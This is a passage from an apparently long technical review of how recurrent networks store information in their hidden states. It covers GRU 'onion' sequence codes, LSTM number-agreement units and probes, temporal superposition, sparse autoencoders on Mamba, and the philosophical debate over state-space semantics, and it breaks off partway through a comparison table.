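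Even a straight line may not consist of true fixed points. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks to remember two numbers from a stream and output their sum. In networks simple enough to analyse exactly, the state drifted slightly at every point on the line that held the answer. Such a line still works if the drift is small over the length of the task. A sentiment network could use one too, since a time constant of 1,000 tokens is long enough for a 175-word review, though not for a novel.

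The geometry can also change abruptly during training. In a network of the same size but with a less restricted weight matrix, the arrangement of slow points changed around the 120th pass through the training data, just before accuracy jumped. In another network, a second arm of slow points appeared around pass 800 without any lasting improvement, and developed into a plane-like structure by about pass 2,500. These findings by Haputhanthri and colleagues are a reason to repeat a geometric reading after further training, even if accuracy has not changed.

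In the Continuous Thought Machine, a recent image classifier, the fixed point moves while the network processes an image. The network runs for 50 steps on each image, with a state of 4,096 numbers and a running record of which units have been active together. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, froze this record at different steps and nearly always found a fixed point that attracted the state. In normal operation, the record changes at every step, and the fixed point moves with it. The state follows one step behind, at an average distance of 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. About 77% of the fixed point's squared motion is the same for every image, so the largest movements reveal little about the image. Hannagan's linear probe could still read the image's class from the state, and at the first step it picked the correct class from 50 possibilities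 79% of the time.

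## Networks that memorise sequences: content stored by magnitude

A network that has to repeat a sequence must store every token and its place in the order, whereas a sentiment network can store most of what it needs as a position along a line. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that small GRUs store sequences in a way that can't be seen by examining single units or fixed directions.

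### The linear representation hypothesis

Many interpretability methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents features (properties of its input) as directions in state space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is very hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature in one network doesn't rule out directions for other features or in other networks.

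Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which linear probes on a transformer trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

### Positions and pairs

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units on a million sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a marker, the network had to repeat the sequence in order, receiving each token it output as its next input. The networks with 48 units got 95% of new sequences exactly right, those with 64 units 97%, and the larger ones practically all.

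The network's only record of the sequence is its hidden state at the end of the input, so the researchers tried to read that vector. They first hypothesised that each position has its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). To test this, they combined the states from two sequences. For example, to make the network output b d a c, they could run it on k d m c and on b f a g. They would then replace the parts of the first state that belong to positions 1 and 3 with the same parts of the second. To find the subspaces, they froze the GRU and trained a rotation of its state space, along with a rule that assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position.

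Their second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as bd, da and ac. Pairs are useful to a network that receives its own output as input, because after it outputs d, the pair da gives the next token. Pairs alone are not enough when tokens repeat. The researchers tested this hypothesis with the same kind of swap, but changed one token at a time, which meant replacing the subspaces of up to two pairs.

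The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence. The last row is for a third hypothesis, that each position has its own scale.

| What the edit assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One scale per position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

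The largest networks fit the first hypothesis, and those with 256 units fit the second. Neither explains how the two smallest sizes solve the task. In a further experiment, the pair edit worked 95% of the time on 64-unit GRUs trained without receiving their own outputs, so small state size is unlikely to have made the search for subspaces fail.

### One scale per position

The third hypothesis came from the behaviour of the update gates. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, which froze those units and so reserved them for particular tokens. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together.

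Closing the gate gradually gives each token a different weight, because each update replaces a share z of the old state. Suppose z is 0.6 for the first token, 0.2 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The third token enters with weight 0.05. The second has 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 left, and the first has 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.456. All three tokens can use the same directions, and their sizes show their order. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation", because a reader has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

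To replace the token at position j, they edited the state like this:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

Here e_new and e_old are codes for the two tokens, learned for the edit and the same at every position. The vector s_j sets the scale at position j, and its main part grows or shrinks exponentially through γ. With 64 units, the edit worked 87% of the time. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which removed most of the edit's ability to adapt to position, the success rate was only 21%.

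The comparison with the first row of the table is slightly unfair because the position edit changed about half the tokens at once, while the scale edit changed only one. But the pair edit also changed one token, and it worked 1% of the time.

More puzzlingly, the scale edit also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. This is probably because s_j has a separate value for every unit, so it can imitate gates that close at different times. A successful scale edit therefore does not rule out a linear description of the same state, so the case for the onion in small networks also depends on the linear edits failing.

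### Peeling a vector

A toy example shows how the reading works. Let a network with two units use the codes a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1), and add the three tokens of a sequence at scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state for b a d is

(0, 1) + 0.1 (1, 0) + 0.01 (0, −1) = (0.1, 0.99)

At each step, the reader finds the token whose code is closest in direction to the state, outputs that token, and subtracts its code, at the current scale, from the state.

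| Step | State | Closest code | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.99) | b | 1 × (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.01) | a | 0.1 × (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −0.01) | d | 0.01 × (0, −1) |

This also works when tokens repeat. The state for b b d is (0, 1.09). Subtracting the first b leaves (0, 0.09), and subtracting the second leaves (0, −0.01). The trained GRU can do the subtraction itself because it receives each token it has just output.

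Each scale must be less than half the one before it, so that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a similar model by hand with a ratio of 0.4 and trained only the token codes and the readout. The model was perfect in all five runs.

Now suppose a linear probe has to find the third token. If the sequences contain only b and d, unit 1 is always 0 and unit 2 has eight possible values:

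| Sequence | ddd | ddb | dbd | dbb | bdd | bdb | bbd | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | −1.11 | −1.09 | −0.91 | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

From left to right, the last token alternates between d and b. A linear probe can switch its prediction only once along this line, but it would need to switch seven times, or 511 times with nine tokens. A multilayer probe can switch more often, but it has to learn all those boundaries, while peeling repeats one simple rule.

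The real probes behaved much as the toy example suggests. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on the final states of 64-unit GRUs. The right-hand column shows the results for GRUs of the same size that never received their own outputs.

| Probe | GRUs with feedback | GRUs without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
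| Onion probe, which peels | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| New GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Someone who had tried only the first two probes might have concluded that the state had lost the sequence, even though the network was repeating it almost perfectly. A failed probe doesn't show that the content is missing, because what a state means can depend on how it is decoded.

Csordás and colleagues go too far when they say that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion. One that they trained recovered a quarter of the sequences, and a large enough multilayer network could in principle learn all the boundaries. Their explanation for why small networks build onions is also incomplete. They point out that 30 symbols in nine positions need far more directions than 64 units can keep separate, whereas an onion needs only 30. But the 64-unit GRUs without feedback solved the task perfectly, with states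 that a linear probe could mostly read. A shortage of units is therefore not enough to produce an onion, because the network also needs feedback to peel it.

### How much freedom a reading should have

Linear probes can miss a lot, but allowing any probe at all would be a mistake. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm, even under intervention. In one experiment, they achieved a perfect match with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task.

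The onion edit is much more constrained. For a 64-unit network, it uses 30 token codes and four scaling vectors, a total of 2,176 numbers. A separate vector for every token at every position would take 17,280. The onion probe is less constrained because it uses a small multilayer network to identify each token. The discussion of number agreement covers controls for probes that are too powerful.

Whether the onion is a counterexample depends partly on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes two requirements: features combine by addition, and a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same feature. Under this definition a feature can have several dimensions, so days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, need not be an exception. The onion meets the first requirement, since the state is a sum, but not the second.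 In the toy network, 0.1 × (0, 1) means b in second place, not a weaker b. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly separates linear representation, in which features add up, from linear accessibility, in which a linear map can recover them. The toy state is linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

It is unclear how common onions are outside this experiment. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, on one artificial task, and the linear edits failed completely only in small networks. The researchers suspect that LSTMs, state-space models and transformers could learn onions too, but didn't test this. An onion is also a poor general memory, because the network must remove six tokens to reach the seventh, whereas a Mamba model can look up its stored pairs in any order.

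Numerical precision sets another limit. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. The 16-bit format bf16 can't represent a change that small to a number near 1, where neighbouring values are at least 0.004 apart. The researchers still found that networks learned onions easily in bf16, perhaps because many units hold redundant copies. They don't know how many tokens an onion can hold.

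### When to stop repeating

A network that repeats a sequence several times must also keep track of how much remains. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained networks to output eight stored tokens two, three or four times and then stop. The networks received no feedback, so the hidden state alone had to determine when to stop.

In ungated RNNs with 128 units, states with the same number of steps left lay close together, whether the network had started with two copies to make or four. Dräger then edited the whole state at the end of a copy:

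T(h) = h + δ̄ + M(h − h̄)

The vector δ̄ is the average change in the state when there is one fewer copy to make, h̄ is the average state, and the matrix M adjusts the change to the particular state. With this edit, the network stopped one copy early and got every token right in 94.4% of new sequences. Adding only an average change worked in 72.8%, so the best edit depends partly on which sequence the state contains.

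Dräger's linear state-space models instead stored the stopping time in the angles between the 64 separate planes in which their states rotated. The planes' contributions to the stop signal largely cancelled during copying and lined up near the correct step. When Dräger rotated the planes independently, the models still output at least 99.9% of the tokens correctly but stopped at the right step less than 5% of the time. Someone inspecting one plane at a time therefore could not have found the stopping time.

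### What occurred, and how long ago

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works best when few features occur together. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to time. The paper's networks must output each input after a fixed delay of k steps, so the state must hold which feature occurred and how long ago.

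In a network with a linear update, an input that arrived s steps ago contributes along the direction

w_s = W_hˢ w_x

where w_x is the direction in which the input enters and W_h is the matrix that updates the state. One feature therefore passes through a series of directions as it ages. Suppose the delay is two steps, and each update turns the state by 120 degrees and shrinks it to 70% of its length. The readout points along 0 degrees, and a ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. An input of 1 that enters at 120 degrees then gives:

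| Steps since input | Angle | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120° | −1.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 240° | −0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0° | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 120° | −0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 240° | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0° | 0.34 | 0.34 |

While the input is stored, it points away from the readout and has no effect on the output. It appears on time at step 2, but wrongly appears again at step 5. The output is also wrong if inputs come too close together. If another input of 1 arrives one step after the first, the output at step 2 is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Sharma and colleagues found that the best networks of this type spread a feature's directions over about 270 degrees when inputs were rare, but only about 90 degrees when they were frequent. Networks with a ReLU in the update itself could avoid the repeated output by erasing old inputs.

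To keep d features for k steps, a state must hold d(k + 1) combinations of feature and age. Sharma and colleagues gave two-unit networks five features, some slightly more important than others, and varied the delay. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises how many features the networks kept. The table's other columns follow from the formula.

| Delay | Combinations for all five features | Features kept | Combinations kept |
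|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 6 |

The number of features falls quickly, but the two units always hold between four and six combinations. Keeping a feature for only part of the delay does not help the network, so it either keeps the feature for the whole delay or drops it. At a delay of three, keeping a second feature would have raised the total from four combinations to eight.

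These counts come from the best of many training runs. In a separate check with a single feature, only about 8% to 54% of trained networks, depending on the design and the delay, had the geometry the researchers describe. Networks of this size are hard to train, though, and Sharma and colleagues found the same strategy in the best networks with 100 units and 75 features.

When the delay varied at random, a feature's directions often collapsed onto one line, and the feature's length partly encoded its age. This resembles the GRUs' onion in reverse, because the newest input is the largest here, while the oldest token is the largest in the GRUs. Sharma and colleagues consider the result preliminary because two units are too few to do this task perfectly.

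## Number agreement in one language model: single units against the whole state

A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, even when other nouns stand between them. After "the boys near the car", the verb should be "greet", even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "car" an attractor. A recurrent network can reliably choose the right form only if its state still contains the subject's number after it has read the attractor.

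Two groups examined how one LSTM language model handles number agreement. The first used probes to read the hidden state as a whole, and the second removed units one at a time. Because both groups used the same trained network, we can compare what each method detected and missed.

### The model and the test

The model comes from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. It has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The researchers trained it only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. To test it, they gave it a sentence up to the verb and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one.

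A model might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The researchers therefore made nonsense versions of their test sentences, replacing each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The English test has 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. The five best LSTMs averaged 81.0% on the originals and 74.1% on the nonsense. Always choosing the more common verb form would score 65.9% and 42.5%.

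### Probes on the whole state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used the released English model, which scored 78.1% on the original sentences and 70.7% on the nonsense ones. They trained ten probes to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They applied each probe to one kind of vector in one layer, at every word of the sentence. The table gives the probes' average accuracy separately for sentences where the model chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one.

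| Vector | First layer, model right | First layer, model wrong | Second layer, model right | Second layer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

To find out when the number information is lost, the researchers chose sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. They trained a separate probe on the cell state at each step and tested it at all the others. A probe should work at another step if the network stores number in the same way at both. The probes from steps 1 to 5 worked on one another's states, but those from the subject and the verb transferred poorly. The researchers concluded that the network uses a short-lived "surface" code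 around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code after it.

When the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the first two steps, before any attractor. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the state contained the wrong number, presumably the attractor's. Giulianelli and colleagues say that the state no longer contains the information at this point, but that can't be quite right, because if a yes/no probe is correct only 30% of the time, reversing its answers makes it correct 70% of the time.

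They then used the probes to correct the state. After the model had read the subject, they moved the output and cell states of both layers a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

h′ = h − 0.5 ∂E/∂h

E is the difference between the probe's prediction and the correct number. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model slightly preferred "suggest" before the edit, but found "suggests" about twice as probable afterward. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense sentences.

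The first of these gains is only three of the 41 original sentences, from 32 correct to 35. The second, 18 sentences out of 369, is more convincing. The edit requires the right answer in advance, so it tests the probes and isn't a practical way to improve a language model. It is a fairly good test, because the effect persisted over the following words, sometimes growing, and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not edited. Edits of the same size in random directions would have made the comparison stronger, but the researchers report none.

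### Removing one unit at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the agreement test each time. They tested mostly on generated sentences, with 600 for every combination of singular and plural nouns. In the hard cases, where the subject and the attractor differ in number, zeroing a unit consistently reduced accuracy to about chance for only two units, both in the second layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means it fell by less than 10%.

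| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| mixed Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. At the subject, each unit's input gate opens and its cell takes on a value that depends on the subject's number. The input gate then closes almost completely while the forget gate stays near 1, which leaves the cell value nearly unchanged, so a later noun such as "car" can't overwrite it. The output gate opens just before the verb, and the unit's output weights favour one verb form over the other.

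The gates need information about the sentence's structure to change at the right moments. To find the source of this information, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression on the whole state to predict how many phrases are open at each word. It explained 85% of the variance. A few units had unusually large weights, including unit 1150, whose activation rises from the subject onwards and drops straight after the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them.

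Unit 1150 has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. A high value in unit 1150 therefore makes the number units keep the stored number and block new ones. But when the researchers removed each of the network's 1,300 units in turn, removing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units must be able to do at least part of its job.

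Neither number unit was needed for simple sentences like "the boys greet", so the network must also store number elsewhere. The researchers trained a linear probe on all the other units at the subject and tested it on later words. The probe worked for several words, then was wrong almost every time around the second noun, because the remaining units had switched to that noun's number. Ten of these short-range units had output weights that separated singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences more than removing random groups of ten did.

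### Where the two studies agree and disagree

Both studies locate number mainly in the second layer, and both find one code that lasts and another that the next noun replaces. The probe that becomes almost always wrong at the second noun also suggests why accuracy fell below chance in the earlier study. A probe trained on a whole layer can give weight to many short-range units, which hold the attractor's number by then.

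The two groups disagree about what causes the errors. According to Giulianelli and colleagues, the network has often stored the subject's number badly from the start. Lakretz and colleagues observed, without giving figures, that the two long-range units (776 and 988) almost always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suspect interference from the short-range units. Some of the difference may come from the test sentences, since one study used real Wikipedia text and the other used sentences generated from 20 nouns. Probing only the two long-range units on the Wikipedia sentences that the model got wrong could settle much of the disagreement.

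Each method missed something that the other found. Removing single units revealed nothing about the short-range code, because no unit was essential to it. The probes showed when the number was readable, but not that two units carried it across the attractor or which weights protected it. Neither study gives the state a complete meaning, because both read a single yes/no fact from a vector that must also help predict every other kind of word.

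In an Italian follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested whether the sparse mechanism was an accident of one network. They examined 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In every one, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on sentences with plural subjects and singular attractors. In seven, the main number unit encoded both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative for the other. Most of the rest had units dedicated to one number.

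The unit reading also led to a prediction of a failure that nobody had yet looked for, which few readings of hidden states have done. If only a few units can carry number past an attractor, the network should have trouble with two such subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it should get "knows" right but fail on "watches". On the inner verbs of Italian sentences like this, the model did worse than chance, while Italian speakers did better than chance.

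### More evidence for single units

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One cell started each line with a high value that slowly fell until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotations, comments or brackets. The quotation cell worked on passages of about 230 characters, although training could not directly link characters more than 100 apart.

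However, in a blog post on these experiments, Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of cells were interpretable and called the hidden state "largely distributed". The evidence for these cells is also mostly text coloured by their values, which shows what a cell tracks but not whether the network depends on that cell. The sentiment neuron did pass a test in which researchers fixed its value.

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, is a much more complete case. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies this recurrent network, whose hidden state consists of 96 channels. Each channel is a grid with one unit for every square of the board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the network will later push a box right from that square.

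The researchers inspected the channels one at a time and labelled 75 of the 96, including 59 that hold parts of the plan. Repeatedly clearing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and clearing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference.

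Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the state to make the network choose a different move. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For channels that track the player's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board after the researchers multiplied its plan-extending weights by 1.4.

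This network is unusually easy to read because it applies the same weights at every square and each of its units has a place on the board, unlike the units of a language model. Its plan is still spread over dozens of channels, so a reader has to combine them to learn what the network will do.

Reading units by eye is also slow. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which the user writes each hypothesis as a function. For example, a function might return 1 for every character of the word SELECT in a database query and 0 elsewhere. The system scores how well each unit matches the function and how well a whole group of units predicts it, which allows a fair comparison of single units and groups on the same hypothesis.

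### Random directions and selective units

The best-known arguments against reading single units come from image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the images that gave a unit its highest values. For one unit, these were handwritten digits with a round lower stroke. They then did the same for random directions, which mix all the units, and the top images again shared visible features. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

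This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the researchers judged the images by eye. Also, if similar images have similar vectors, the few images that score highest along almost any direction will look alike. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later comparison in which units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did.

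Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units with a clear meaning matter more. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average value for the class of image it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6. The researchers then removed units and measured the damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits, and it was −0.428 in a larger network for photographs.

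Removing one unit at a time can mislead, because if two units carry the same information, the network may not need both. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos avoided it by penalising selectivity during training. Their networks did not need selective units, and selectivity sometimes made them perform worse.

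None of this contradicts the agreement results. Morcos and colleagues measured damage over a whole test set, and by that standard unit 988 would look unimportant too, since removing it made little difference on the mixed Wikipedia sentences. Its role appeared only in the generated sentences with singular subjects, and most clearly when a plural attractor came before the verb. Image classifiers of this kind also have no gates, and that difference may matter a great deal.

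### Are the coordinate axes special?

Suppose we rotate the state space, replacing every state h with g = Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix. This loses no information, because h = Qᵀg. If a linear probe has weights w on the old states, a probe with weights Qw does equally well on the new ones. But each new unit is a mixture of the old units, so the old unit labels no longer apply. Whether the original axes mean anything therefore depends on how the network computes.

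In a purely linear network, they need not mean anything. If h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, then

g_t = (QAQᵀ) g_{t-1} + (QB) x_t

which is a network of the same form. With its readout rotated to match, it gives the same outputs, and training could just as well have produced it.

Squashing functions break this symmetry because they act on each coordinate separately. Applying tanh to (2, 0) gives (0.96, 0). If we first rotate (2, 0) by 45 degrees, apply tanh, and rotate back, we get (1.26, 0).

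Gates give a more specific reason to store each fact in its own unit. In the two-unit code h = A(1, 1) + B(1, −1), A is 1 if a quotation is open and B is 1 if the subject is plural. When both are true, the state is (2, 0). If the subject's number is no longer needed but the quotation is still open, the state has to become (1, 1). A forget gate can only multiply each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't turn the 0 into a 1. The network would have to compute the correction and add it through the input gate. If unit 1 held A and unit 2 held B, a forget gate of (1, 0) would erase B and keep A.

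So an LSTM benefits from giving a fact its own coordinate if it must keep that fact while replacing others. This would explain why the subject's number occupies its own units, while the latest noun's number, which can be overwritten, is spread over many. Radford and colleagues made a similar guess about the sentiment neuron, but this is still an explanation after the fact. A direct test would be to train LSTMs whose gates act along rotated axes and see whether the number information lines up with those axes.

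The argument is much weaker for some newer models. In the Mamba-2 equation, a single number α_t multiplies the whole state of a channel, so rotating h_t, B_t and C_t together leaves every output unchanged. The recurrence gives the original coordinates no special role, so any such role would have to come from the parts of the model that compute B_t and C_t.

### What a probe shows

A probe can recover information that the network never uses, as the parity network with an unused third unit showed. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a network that had to restore missing word endings in Basque. Even when the network chose the wrong ending, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right one.

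Those probes were neural networks with two hidden layers, and a powerful probe may learn the task on its own. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

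For number agreement, one could label each noun by a coin toss and train a probe to predict the label of the sentence's subject. Suppose one probe scores 95% on number and 90% on the coin-toss labels, while a simpler one scores 92% and 55%. We learn more about the state from the simpler probe, because it could memorise much less. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of units. Comparing selectivity as well as accuracy can change the conclusion. In ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but considerably more selective on the second.

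A control task can't show that the network uses the information a probe finds. Giulianelli and colleagues didn't run one, but they corrected the hidden state, which directly tests whether the network uses that information.

### Sparse autoencoders and subspaces

One compromise between reading single units and reading the whole vector is to break the vector into meaningful directions. The main reason to do this, given in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), is that single units often respond to several unrelated things. The paper also notes that in a nonlinear network, making a vector longer can switch later units on or off, so a direction may have a different effect at a different strength.

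A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths a, usually longer than h, and rebuilds h from them:

a = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d a + b_d

Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_i. The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature.

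Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained an autoencoder on Mamba-130m and found features with a clear meaning. Feature 6888, for example, was active only at the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles. But feature 4454 responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12", times in tables and capital letters in a Spanish film title. An autoencoder can therefore produce features as mixed as the units it was supposed to replace.

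They also compared the 12,288 Mamba features with those of Pythia-70m, a small transformer, over ten million tokens. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens at which both were active by the number at which at least one was. Each Mamba feature's best match scored between 0.23 and 0.41. The researchers classed a feature as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35, and 99.98% of the features met that threshold.

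This is too generous, because Nagaraj and colleagues took the threshold from the scores themselves and had no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active at a share p of tokens would score about p/(2 − p). That is 0.005 when p is 0.01, so a score of 0.38 would be impressive, but when p is 0.55 the score expected by chance is already 0.38. They acknowledge that random pairs would provide a better standard.

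In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a state-space model that limit its performance. In one layer of Mamba-130M, they selected what they call subspaces, whose activations varied strongly across inputs and whose removal worsened next-token predictions. They then multiplied these activations by 5 or 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this kind of edit improved performance by an average of 8.27% without further training.

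The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence of what the subspaces mean. The procedure selected 668 of 768, or 87%, which is a lot for a bottleneck. Multiplying that many by 5 or 2 is close to scaling the whole layer, and comparing the result with scaling all 768 would show whether the selection matters.

Neither study decomposes the complete recurrent state. Nagaraj and colleagues used the residual stream. Mohan and colleagues recorded activations from the recurrent block as vectors of 768 numbers, but the state that a Mamba layer carries forward is a much larger matrix. Training a sparse autoencoder on that matrix would come closer to reading the whole state, and researchers could then test its features with interventions like those on the agreement model.

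## Whether states of different networks can share a meaning

In one LSTM, unit 776 carries the information that the subject is plural. There is no reason to expect unit 776 to do the same if the model is retrained from different random weights. Yet it seems natural to say that the original and retrained networks can both be in a state that means "the subject is plural". Around 1990, philosophers began arguing about whether this makes sense, with much smaller networks in mind.

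### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that the closer two concepts' positions are, the more similar their meanings. He illustrated this with a space in which faces that look alike lie near each other. It had three axes for facial features, though he thought a realistic space would need at least twenty.

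Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named this view "state-space semantics" and attacked it in a 1992 book. They objected that nearness makes sense only within one space. To compare your concept with mine, we would first have to show that our spaces have the same axes and that the axes mean the same things. But the theory was supposed to provide a way to tell whether something of yours means the same as something of mine.

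Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, describe two people who have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one thinks the state is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, and the theory does not define a distance between points in the two spaces.

We can't subtract one network's state of two numbers from another network's state of three. If both states have two numbers, we can subtract them, but the result is meaningless unless each unit does the same job in both networks.

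### Distances instead of coordinates

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing two networks by the distances between their states, ignoring the coordinates. The researcher gives both networks the same m inputs, measures all m(m − 1)/2 distances between the resulting vectors in each network, and calculates the correlation between the two lists. Laakso and Cottrell developed the method further in a 2000 paper.

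Here is a small invented example with three colours and three networks.

| | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| Purple | (0.3, 0) | (0.7, 0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.4) |
| Green | (0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.9, −0.7) | (0.3, 0) |
| Distance from red to purple | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Distance from red to green | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
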